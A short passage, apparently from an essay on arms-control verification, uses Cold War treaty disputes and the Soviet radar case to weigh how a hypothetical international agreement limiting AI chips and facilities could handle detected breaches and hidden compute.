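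These cases are famous partly because they were hard to settle, so they probably make detected breaches look harder to remedy than they usually are. In 1979 the Carter administration told the Senate that every Soviet activity it had questioned under earlier arms treaties had either stopped or had a satisfactory explanation. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan, replied that Carter had simply accepted violations. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a private settlement means that the violator stopped or that the accuser gave up.

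The United States could wait for a change of leadership in Moscow because the radar was years from completion. An AI agreement that limited chips and buildings might give other governments similar time, but not against a government that already had enough chips hidden, because they would have no unfinished structure to bargain over.
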